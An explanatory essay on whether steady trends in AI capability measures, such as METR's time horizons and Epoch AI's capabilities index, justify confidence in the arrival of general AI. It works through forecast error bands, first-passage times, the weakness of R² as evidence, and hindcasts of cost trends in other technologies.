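# Can a steady rate of AI progress justify confidence in reaching general AI?

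## What is the argument from a steady trend to general AI?

Trend extrapolation is a way of forecasting when a quantity will reach a given level. The forecaster assumes that the quantity will keep changing at the same regular rate as in the past. In artificial intelligence, the level of interest is usually general AI (AGI, for artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ, and the forecast date depends on which one the forecaster uses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, treats trend extrapolation as one of several methods, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on the growth of computing power.

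People were making forecasts from steady trends before they applied the method to AI. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue, a forecast now known as Moore's law. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* places a chart by METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, in the same tradition. Researchers and investors study that chart for signs that AI progress is slowing or speeding up.

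### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage does not gain the same amount each year. It multiplies by the same factor each year, so the amounts it gains keep getting larger. Take something that starts at 1 and doubles annually:

| Year | Value | Gain over the year before | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
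| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 |

On an ordinary chart, the values form a curve that gets steeper. On a logarithmic scale, they form a straight line because equal multiples take up equal space, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. Growth of 10% a year also gives a straight line, but a flatter one. The slope is the number of doublings a year, and its inverse is the doubling time.

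Suppose something important happens when the value reaches 1,024. That takes ten doublings, so the forecast is year 10. If the threshold was really 4,096, the date moves only to year 12, because a fourfold mistake is two doublings. But if the doubling time lengthens to two years from year 5 onwards, the value does not reach 1,024 until year 15.

### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests do not produce a long trend line to extend, because models soon get nearly every question right and their scores on the harder tests that follow are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can forecast how future models will score on tests that have not been written. Two measures are meant to solve this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale.

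METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts, where length means the time a skilled person needs. To find it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no successful attempt for a task, a researcher estimates the time. The model then tries each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models generally fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The version of the test in use in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

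A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a capable person new to the project, not how long the model works unaided. An experienced employee would already know the code and might need less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks near the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended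 ones.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score per model. It is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model together with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. The slope is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so if scores rise steadily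 over the years, that steadiness is not built into the method.

Forecasters plot the ECI on a linear axis because the index behaves like a logarithm. On any one benchmark, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. This factor varies between benchmarks. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

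### Three things called variance

Someone who says that AI progress has "low variance" may mean any of three quantities, and each affects a forecast differently.

Measurement error, the uncertainty about the true value of a single data point, is large for time horizons. METR (2026) put it at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models, which fail too few tasks to show where their limit lies. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of error. The human times are also rough, with about 80% of single attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length.

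Much of this error has little effect on the slope of a trend line. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too high by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without tilting. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested moved horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the error would grow with task length, and the line could tilt.

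Scatter is the distance of the points from the fitted line. Measurement error causes some of it, but some would remain even if the measurements were perfect, because companies release models at irregular intervals and some releases improve more than others.

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope. METR reported one in November 2026 after an investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

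The three are hard to tell apart as they happen. When Opus 4.6 came out, its estimated horizon was double that of the previous leader, which was only two months older. Lee wrote that nobody could yet say whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

Low scatter around a trend line means that a forecaster knows the past slope well. Whether the slope will hold depends on persistence, the tendency of a rate of progress to stay the same from one period to the next. Low scatter doesn't establish persistence, because points can stay close to a line for years before the trend bends.

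### The argument, premise by premise

The usual statement of the argument is short. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic of his who points to the exponential growth of METR's measure and the ECI and concludes: "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." ("Timelines" are expected dates for general AI.) Written out in full, the reasoning takes more steps:

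1. A measure of AI capability has risen at a steady rate for some years.
2. It will go on rising at about that rate.
3. The measure tracks general ability, so that a higher score means a system closer to general AI.
4. General AI lies at a known height on the measure, the threshold.
5. So general AI will arrive around the crossing date, when the trend line reaches the threshold.

Premise 1, that the trend has been steady, directly supports premise 2. If a rate of progress has held across several generations of models, that is some reason to expect it to hold for a while longer. People can dispute how strong this reason is and how far ahead it applies, but a steady past rate is at least the right kind of evidence.

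A steady trend is no evidence that the measure tracks general ability. An index of how fast models do arithmetic could rise perfectly steadily and have no bearing on whether they could run a laboratory. Sceptics can cite METR's own finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for its software and research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks there than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. Even within software work, the scale may be uneven. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps and look the same on the chart.

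A steady trend also doesn't show where the threshold for general AI lies. The ECI has no natural candidate, since a value on its own is "an abstract number", according to Epoch AI. Time horizons are measured in hours, but a horizon of a working month or year would not necessarily amount to general AI. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge, and results that no program can score.

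### Who argues this way

In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, who works at METR, describes the view that AI progress is remarkably regular as well as rapid. In his account, argument plays almost no part in persuading people of this. Most start out suspicious, but they repeatedly find that the trend lines predict what happens next better than their own implicit guesses, and they eventually accept the view.

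That is an appeal to track record, and it supports premise 2 by comparison, because anyone who distrusts the line has to forecast some other way, and the alternatives have done worse. The point is fair but limited. Predicting next year's models better than a hunch would is much easier than naming the year in which a line will cross a threshold many doublings away. Becker claims only the first, and describes the post as mostly illustrative.

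Becker also partly answers the worry that software tasks are unrepresentative. He starts from an assumption he does not take literally, that AI's abilities are at different levels but improve at the same rate, so that writing quality or research taste also doubles every three to seven months. Software tasks would then not need to represent every ability, because a field in which AI lags by a factor of 40 to 100 would be five to seven doublings behind, a delay of sixteen months to four years. But he suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train their models. If so, part of the apparent acceleration since 2024 reflects progress on a narrowing range of abilities.

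*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, makes a fuller case by extending more than one trend. In September 2026, models could do roughly three-hour tasks on METR's test with an 80% success rate. If the rate of improvement since 2024 continues, they would manage month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two after that. Revenue from the most advanced AI is about $100 billion a year and more than tripling annually, which would take it to $10 trillion around 2030. The article supposes that systems earning that much would be close to general AI, but a footnote calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess, so premise 4 rests on a guess in this version of the argument.

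The article supports premise 2 with more than the steadiness of the trends. It examines what drives them, chiefly computing power and research staff, and judges that both can keep growing until at least 2028 but expects them to run into limits around 2030. It therefore concludes that either general AI arrives by about then or progress slows markedly. The author very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario, with transformative systems in the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. All three figures may shift by 25 points "depending on the day". Company leaders sometimes sound more confident. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that "if the exponential continues" AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. His claim is conditional on premise 2 and assumes the two premises after it.

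### Confidence in what?

"The trend is steady, so I am confident" can express confidence in any of three predictions. The most modest is that the trend will continue for another year or two. This requires only that premise 2 hold over that short period, and a steady record supports it more than the other two. 80,000 Hours assumes by default that rapid progress will continue for at least two more years, barring an agreement to slow down or a major economic disruption.

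The argument justifies confidence that general AI will come by a particular date only if all its premises hold, so doubts about them compound. If someone accepts the first premise as certain and gives each of the next three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the argument supports only about 51% confidence. General AI could still come by that date along a path the trend line does not describe, but the trend would not be the reason to expect it.

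Confidence that general AI will come at all depends much less on the rate of progress. If the slope of the trend line halves, the line still reaches any given height, only later. The prediction would fail if the line leveled off too low or measured the wrong thing. People usually hold this belief for other reasons anyway. 80,000 Hours observes that humans learn messy, ill-defined jobs with a few decades of practice, so a machine should in principle be able to do the same. It thinks most of the likely obstacles can eventually be overcome, though with a delay into the late 2030s. A person can hold that view, expect next year's models to fall close to the trend line, and still have very little idea about 2030.

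## How do slope and variance become a range of dates?

A trend line gives a date by simple division:

years to crossing = doublings needed ÷ doublings per year

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours and general AI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year. That is 125 times today's horizon, or about 7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, or 3 times a year, the trend reaches 2,000 hours in 7 ÷ 3 = 2.3 years. These inputs are all assumptions for illustration.

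The division doesn't show how wrong the date might be. To get a range, a forecaster has to estimate how much progress varies from year to year and assume something about what follows an unusually good or bad year.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Let y be the level of the measure, counted in doublings, and μ the slope. Someone who fits a line by regression on time usually has this model in mind:

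y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The term e(t) is a shock that affects only year t. If the slope is 3 doublings a year and this year's value is one doubling above the line, the forecast for next year doesn't change. The value is expected to return to the line, so next year's expected gain is 2 doublings instead of 3.

In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

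Here the drift μ is again the slope and n(t) is the year's shock. After a year that comes in one doubling high, the expected gain next year is still 3, so every later forecast is one doubling higher too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, make the difference visible by substituting the equation into itself, year after year:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

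This is the regression model with the sum of all shocks so far in place of the single shock at the end. Farmer and Lafond apply it to falling costs, but the algebra is the same for a rising score.

A fixed trend and a random walk can look alike at first glance on a chart. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a teaching note, plots 100 simulated points from each, with the same slope and the same size of shock. The fixed-trend points jump back and forth across the trend line, while the random-walk points wander to one side and stay there for long stretches.

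The fixed trend and the random walk give very different error bands. Assume for now that the forecaster knows the slope exactly. Under the fixed trend, the only error in a forecast is the shock in the year being forecast, so a 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the line, however far ahead that year is. Under the random walk, the error in a forecast T years ahead is the sum of T yearly shocks. Because the shocks are independent, the variance of that sum is T times the variance of one shock, and the band widens with the square root of T. A four-year forecast has a band twice as wide as a one-year forecast.

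Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, show how the narrow band can fail. They fitted one straight line to the logarithm of US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, then extended both to 1987. If output had followed a fixed trend, both lines should have come reasonably close to its actual 1987 level. Neither did, the two lines were not close to each other, and their error bands also missed the actual level.

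AI measures probably contain both kinds of shock. A lucky run on a test, or a model released two months late, shifts one data point but not the next. A better training method also shifts later points, because later models keep the gain. The data alone don't show how much of a deviation comes from each kind. Stock and Watson had the same difficulty with economic output, and compared it to deciding from a chart alone whether the 1975 downturn was permanent or temporary. For technology in general, Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because it forecast more accurately on average, especially over short periods.

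The random walk has a weakness when measurements are poor. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, points out that a regression line passes through the centre of the data and hardly moves when a new point is added, whereas a random-walk forecast starts from the latest value. Any error in that value carries over into the forecast. If the latest value is off by the factor of two that METR allows for, the true horizon in the example might be 8 hours. The threshold would then be 8 doublings away and the slope measured over six years would be a little lower, so the crossing would come in 2.8 years. With a true horizon of 32 hours, it would come in 1.9 years.

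### From yearly noise to forecast error

Nobody knows the true slope, so a realistic band has to include the error in estimating it. Farmer and Lafond derive a formula that includes this error for the random walk. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m the number of yearly changes in the forecaster's data.

The true value T years from now will be today's value, plus μT, plus T new shocks. The forecast is today's value plus T times the estimated slope. Subtracting one from the other removes today's value and leaves

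error = T × (true slope − estimated slope) + the sum of T future shocks

The future shocks have a variance of K² each, so together they contribute K²T. The estimated slope is the average of m past changes, and an average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. The error in the slope counts T times over, once for each year of the forecast, and multiplying a quantity by T multiplies its variance by T². It therefore contributes K²T²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add up:

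variance of the error = K² × (T + T²/m)

The part from future shocks would remain even with unlimited data. The part from the slope shrinks as the record gets longer, but it grows with the square of T and becomes the larger of the two once T exceeds the length of the record.

The forecaster must also correct for estimating K from the same m changes. A short record can vary less than the process that produced it, which makes the errors larger relative to the estimated noise. This multiplies the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3). The factor is 1.12 with twenty yearly changes, 1.67 with six, and infinite with three.

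This is how the standard error grows if K is one doubling a year and m is 6:

| Years ahead | Fixed trend, slope known | Random walk, slope known | Random walk, slope estimated | Random walk, slope and noise estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

All the errors are in doublings. Ten years out, an error of 6.7 doublings is a factor of about 100.

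Testing more models each year would do little to improve the estimate of the slope. The average of the yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel out. Monthly data would give a better estimate of the noise and nearly remove the small-sample correction, but six years of monthly data would make the estimate of the slope no more precise than six years of annual data.

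The formula also treats each year's shock as independent of the one before. Farmer and Lafond found signs that good years tend to follow good years, so they added a parameter for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next. This makes the errors larger.

### The example with its error

The example needs two more assumptions: noise of one doubling a year, and six yearly changes to estimate from. The forecast runs 2.33 years ahead, so

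T + T²/m = 2.33 + 5.44/6 = 3.24

The standard error is the square root of 3.24, or 1.8 doublings. At 3 doublings a year, that is 0.6 years. The small-sample factor raises the error to 2.3 doublings, or 0.8 years. If shocks also carry over from year to year, the error rises to about 0.9 years. This uses the degree of carryover that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecasting errors across 53 technologies, although their formula for this case is only rough with so little data.

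An error of 2.3 doublings is a factor of five, so the forecaster expects a horizon of 2,000 hours in 2.3 years but would not be surprised by 400 or 10,000. The same uncertainty is much smaller when expressed as a date, because at this rate of progress a fivefold shortfall takes less than a year to make up.

Dividing by the slope is a shortcut that makes the range look symmetrical. It is better to find when the upper and lower edges of the band reach the threshold. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors, scaled by the estimated noise, follow Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. With six yearly changes, 80% of errors fall within about 1.5 units of the centre and 95% within about 2.6. The upper edge of the 80% band reaches 2,000 hours after 1.6 years and the lower edge after 3.5. For the 95% band, the range is 1.3 to 4.9 years. Both ranges stretch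 further on the late side because a later crossing leaves more time for shocks to accumulate and for the effect of an error in the slope to grow.

### Which slope, and how much noise?

The example assumes a doubling time of four months. Joel Becker's post used a range of three to seven months in its discussion of other abilities. At seven months, 7 doublings take 49 months, or 4.1 years. This change in slope moves the central date 1.8 years later, more than twice the 0.8-year error from the formula.

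| Doubling time | Yearly noise | Central estimate | Standard error | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 doubling | 2.3 years | 0.8 years | 1.6 to 3.5 years |
| 4 months | 1.5 doublings | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 to 4.4 years |
| 4 months | 3 doublings | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 0.9 to 9.9 years |
| 7 months | 1 doubling | 4.1 years | 2.0 years | 2.5 to 7.7 years |

The formula includes error in the slope, but it still gives a narrow range for the four-month case because it covers only one source of that error. It assumes that all the data share a single constant slope, which a short record can only estimate imprecisely. With six yearly changes and noise of one doubling, the standard error of the slope is about 0.4 doublings a year. A seven-month doubling time means 1.7 doublings a year, more than three standard errors below the four-month rate of 3. If two forecasters disagree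 by that much, sampling error is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, they are using periods of history with different rates.

Nau uses the S&P 500 share index to show how much this choice can matter. From 1950 to 2009 the index rose by about 0.56% a month on average. But it grew quickly in the 1950s and stagnated in the 1970s, so a forecaster using only one of those decades would have projected a very different future. The choice also affects the noise. When Nau forecast the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar four weeks ahead, the 95% range was 1.350 to 1.486 with ten years of data, and 1.306 to 1.530 with data from 2008 onwards only.

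A forecaster who suspects a trend break will want to drop the older data, since they may describe a rate that no longer applies. But this leaves less data for estimating the current rate. The rate since 2024, which 80,000 Hours extends in its forecast, comes from less than three years of progress. In the four-month example, with the noise treated as known, using two yearly changes instead of six raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.2 doublings. Dropping the older data discards useful information if the slope has been constant, but keeping them biases the estimate if it has changed. The formula doesn't help with this decision because it assumes a constant slope.

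The slope matters more than the noise in this example partly because the assumed noise is low, at a third of the yearly improvement. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the noise was about half the yearly improvement for transistor costs and about equal to it for DNA sequencing. They also found that faster-improving technologies tended to be noisier. If the noise is as large as the yearly improvement, the 80% range in the four-month case runs from under one year to almost ten, and the seven-month estimate falls well inside it. Confidence in a date therefore requires evidence that AI progress is steadier, relative to its speed, than progress in those two technologies was.

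Even the wider ranges leave out some sources of error. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* distinguishes four: random shocks, errors in the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and the possibility that the process behind the data will not continue. Standard intervals usually include only random shocks. The random walk with drift is one of the few models with a simple formula that also includes parameter errors. That formula still omits the last two sources, and being wrong about either could easily throw the forecast off by more than 0.8 years.

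### When does the line first cross?

Farmer and Lafond's formula describes where the measure will be on a given date. A forecast of general AI asks the reverse question, namely when the measure will first reach a given level. Mathematicians call this a first-passage problem, and it has an exact answer for a random walk that moves continuously and has a known positive drift. If the threshold is a doublings away, the slope is μ and the yearly noise is σ, then

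mean time to crossing = a/μ

variance of the time to crossing = aσ²/μ³

At the moment of crossing, the measure has risen by exactly a. That rise is the drift, μ times the elapsed time, plus the accumulated shocks. The shocks average zero, so μ times the mean crossing time must equal a. The mean crossing time is therefore a/μ, or distance divided by speed, and noise does not change it.

The variance of the crossing time follows from the total rise being fixed at a. If the crossing comes late, the drift has contributed more than a, and the shocks must have offset the excess. So μ times the crossing time has the same variance as the accumulated shocks. That variance is σ² for each year of the average wait, which is a/μ years, so it equals σ²a/μ. Dividing by μ² gives the variance of the crossing time, σ²a/μ³.

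In the example, the mean is 2.33 years and the variance is 7/27, so the standard deviation is 0.51 years. This is a little below the earlier 0.6 because the slope is known here. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, where the 80% range also extended further.

If the slope μ halves, the average wait doubles and, because μ is cubed in the variance, the standard deviation of the wait nearly triples. Shocks then have more time to accumulate, and the measure takes longer to recover each doubling lost to a shock.

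The model also gives a 100% probability that the measure will eventually cross the threshold, for any positive slope and any finite threshold. Crossing would be certain even if it required a thousand doublings and the slope were one doubling a century. This certainty comes from the forecaster's assumptions that the drift is constant and positive and that the measure has no ceiling. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that the measure will level off below the threshold has to include that separately. The probability of ever crossing is then at most 80%, and the formulas for the mean and variance apply only to the cases without such a ceiling.

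### Why a high R² is weak evidence

People who defend a trend often point to how well the line fits. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. An R² of 0.98 seems to mean that time explains almost everything and that surprises are unlikely.

Econometricians have known for decades that R² is unreliable when the data come from a random walk. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks with no drift, which are as likely to go down as up at each step. A straight line fitted to such a series has an R² of about 0.44, regardless of the series' length. They also found that the standard tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one.

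Stock and Watson got much the same result by simulation. They generated 1,000 driftless random walks of 150 points and regressed each on time. The median R² was 0.42, and a test that should find a trend by mistake in 10% of cases found one in 91% of the walks. In the series they print as typical, R² was 0.66, even though there was no underlying trend to forecast from.

AI scores have really risen, but a high R² can still make a forecast look more precise than it is. R² compares the scatter around the line with the total rise, so when the rise is very large, R² is high almost regardless of the noise. A six-year random walk with the example's inputs, growth of 3 doublings a year and yearly noise of one doubling, gives an R² of about 0.99. If the noise is as large as the yearly improvement, R² is still typically around 0.9. Yet the 80% range for the crossing date is 1.6 to 3.5 years in the first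 case and 0.9 to 9.9 years in the second, which is too wide to be of much use.

The regression also understates the uncertainty in the slope. Its standard error is calculated from the scatter around the line, assuming that each point deviates independently. But in a random walk, neighbouring points share most of their past shocks, and the fitted line tilts to follow them. For the calmer series, the regression would typically give a standard error for the slope of about 0.15 doublings a year, when the true figure is about 0.42.

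The deviations from the line can mislead too. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) reports that fitting a line to a random walk leaves artificial cycles in the deviations, with a typical length of 0.83 of the whole record. In six years of data, a typical cycle would last about five years. A forecaster who saw points fall below the line and then rise above it might conclude that progress had slowed and then accelerated, even if the slope had never changed.

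The Durbin–Watson statistic is more informative than R². Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, proved that it is a valuable guide for separating a fixed trend from a random walk, which the standard F-test cannot do adequately. It measures how much each deviation from the line resembles the one before. Its value is near 2 when the deviations are independent and near 0 when they wander slowly. In Stock and Watson's typical series, it was 0.16. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used the statistic to check a related method, which predicts a product's cost from its cumulative production. In about half of their cases, the statistic was lower than R², which they took as a warning that the apparent relationship might be spurious.

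With a short record, even this check is weak. For seven yearly points, the Durbin–Watson statistic averages roughly 1.9 for a random walk and 2.4 for a fixed trend with independent scatter, but it varies too much from one series to another for that gap to distinguish them reliably. Most of Farmer and Lafond's cost records were also too short for formal tests of whether shocks persist, so they pooled the forecasting errors of many technologies instead.

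## How well have steady trends predicted other technologies?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of general AI against the outcome, but trend forecasts for other technologies are old enough to check. Farmer and Lafond, whose error formula produced the ranges above, checked such forecasts with a hindcast, which means forecasting later years using only the data available at some past date, then measuring the errors.

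### A hindcast of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of data, averaged the five yearly changes, and extended that average trend up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting date forward a year and repeated this until they reached the end of the data, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

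The forecasts are far from independent, because neighbouring ones share most of their data. Long records also supply many more forecasts than short ones. Judging by record lengths, milk alone accounts for about 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total, and only nine records are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found much the same pattern when they gave every technology equal weight. They also simulated datasets with the same record lengths and overlaps, and ran the same forecasting test on them to see how much error chance could produce.

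The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice what independent shocks imply, which makes a typical error about 1.4 times as large. The difference could be explained by shocks carrying over from one year to the next, which Farmer and Lafond measure with a parameter θ. A θ of 0.63, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next, matched the errors well at almost every horizon.

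Carryover may not explain all of the extra error. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the records, the weighted average was only 0.25. They chose 0.63 because it reproduces the forecasting errors, so the model's close match to those errors is not an independent check. Changes of slope may account for part of the gap, since the records contain several clear trend breaks and the model has no term for them. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who assumes independent shocks should widen the error band by about 40%.

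Forecast errors can be large even when their likely size is known. For example, the cost of a technology near the middle of the sample falls by 7% a year, with yearly noise of 7 percentage points. A forecaster using five yearly changes would predict that the cost will halve in ten years. With θ at 0.63, the standard error is a factor of about 1.6, so the cost could easily end up at 30% of its starting level, or at 80%.

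Forecasts for these technologies were usually better when they used longer records. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test with windows of up to 16 yearly changes, and the errors kept shrinking as the windows grew, roughly as they should if slopes are constant. This is some evidence against basing an AI forecast only on the rate since 2024, although it would be weak evidence if the AI trend really did change that year.

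Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. There is some evidence of bias in longer forecasts, but it comes from few technologies.

### The 13 technologies left out

The significance test that removed 13 technologies used each technology's entire record, including the years being forecast, so no forecaster at the time could have applied it. A technology that improved for eight years and then stalled for fifteen might fail the test, and its bad forecasts would be missing from the count.

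Many of the 13, including crude oil, motor gasoline, corn and cane sugar, are less troubling than that because few people would have expected them to get steadily cheaper. Nuclear electricity is a more troubling omission because its cost rose when experts had expected much lower costs. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

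The 53 technologies in the hindcast all passed a significance test for improvement over their whole record, including the years being forecast. AI would pass the same test today, but only on its record so far. The hindcast therefore measures how far costs stray from a trend among technologies that improved over the whole period. Someone forecasting AI also needs to know the chance that a technology now improving will stop, and the hindcast understates that chance by an unknown amount.

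The sample was already selective before the test. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost records they could find, and 39 of the 53 technologies fall into their chemical category, many of them from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, warn of a strong sample bias because the records come from published examples of falling costs. Removing half the technologies at random left the pattern of errors unchanged, which suggests that no small group is responsible for the result. But this check can't correct for products that never entered the database.

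### Faster technologies were noisier

The sample also shows how noise varies with the speed of improvement. In the table, a rate of 1 means the cost halves every year.

| Technology | Years of data | Halvings of cost a year | Yearly noise, in halvings | Noise ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 34 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
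| Transistors | 38 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.0 |

Across all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, and both K and the rate are in natural logarithms (one halving or doubling is 0.69). The line accounts for 87% of the variation in noise. They knew of no reason to expect such a relation in advance. One of their suggestions is that investment in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return, and another is that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

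As an illustration, we can apply the line to the worked example, in which AI's time horizon doubles 3 times a year. That rate is 2.08 in natural logarithms, for which the line gives a K of 1.60, or 2.3 doublings a year. The example assumed noise of only one doubling. Using the larger value raises the standard error of the crossing date from 0.6 years to about 1.4, if the noise is treated as known and the shocks as independent.

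This figure is uncertain, partly because the assumed AI rate is about two and a half times that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data. Only the five fastest technologies improved by more than about 12% a year, so they largely determine the line. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve that is straight when both axes are logarithmic. At AI's rate, that curve gives noise of only 1.2 doublings a year and a standard error of 0.7 years. The two fits describe the observed technologies about equally well, but the line gives twice the curve's error when both are extended to AI.

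The data also measure costs, and a doubling of the time horizon has no fixed equivalent in halvings of cost. The ratio of noise to rate is therefore safer to apply to AI than either number alone. If the time horizon doubled three times for every halving of some underlying cost, the rate and the noise would both be three times as large for the time horizon as for the cost, and their ratio would be the same. The ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1 for the five fast technologies in the table, which would mean noise of 1.5 to 3 doublings a year for AI. The worked example assumed a ratio of one third, lower than that of any technology in the table.

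### Does production predict better than the calendar?

Time trends treat progress as a result of passing years, but experience curves offer a more plausible explanation. In an experience curve, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn by making it. If production drives progress in this way, forecasts that use production data should be more accurate than forecasts based on time alone.

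Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 of the same technologies. They assumed that the forecaster knew all future production exactly, which gave the experience curve a considerable advantage, but it was still only slightly more accurate than the time trend. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The reason is that cumulative production grew at a nearly constant rate for most of these products. Each doubling then takes about the same time, so a fixed percentage fall in price per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar panels, cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, and the price fell by 0.38% for each 1% increase in it. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 12% a year, the same as the rate measured directly against time. Adding up production over the years also smooths out its fluctuations. Lafond and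 colleagues derived a formula which implies that, if production grows by 10% a year, cumulative production is less than a quarter as noisy as yearly production.

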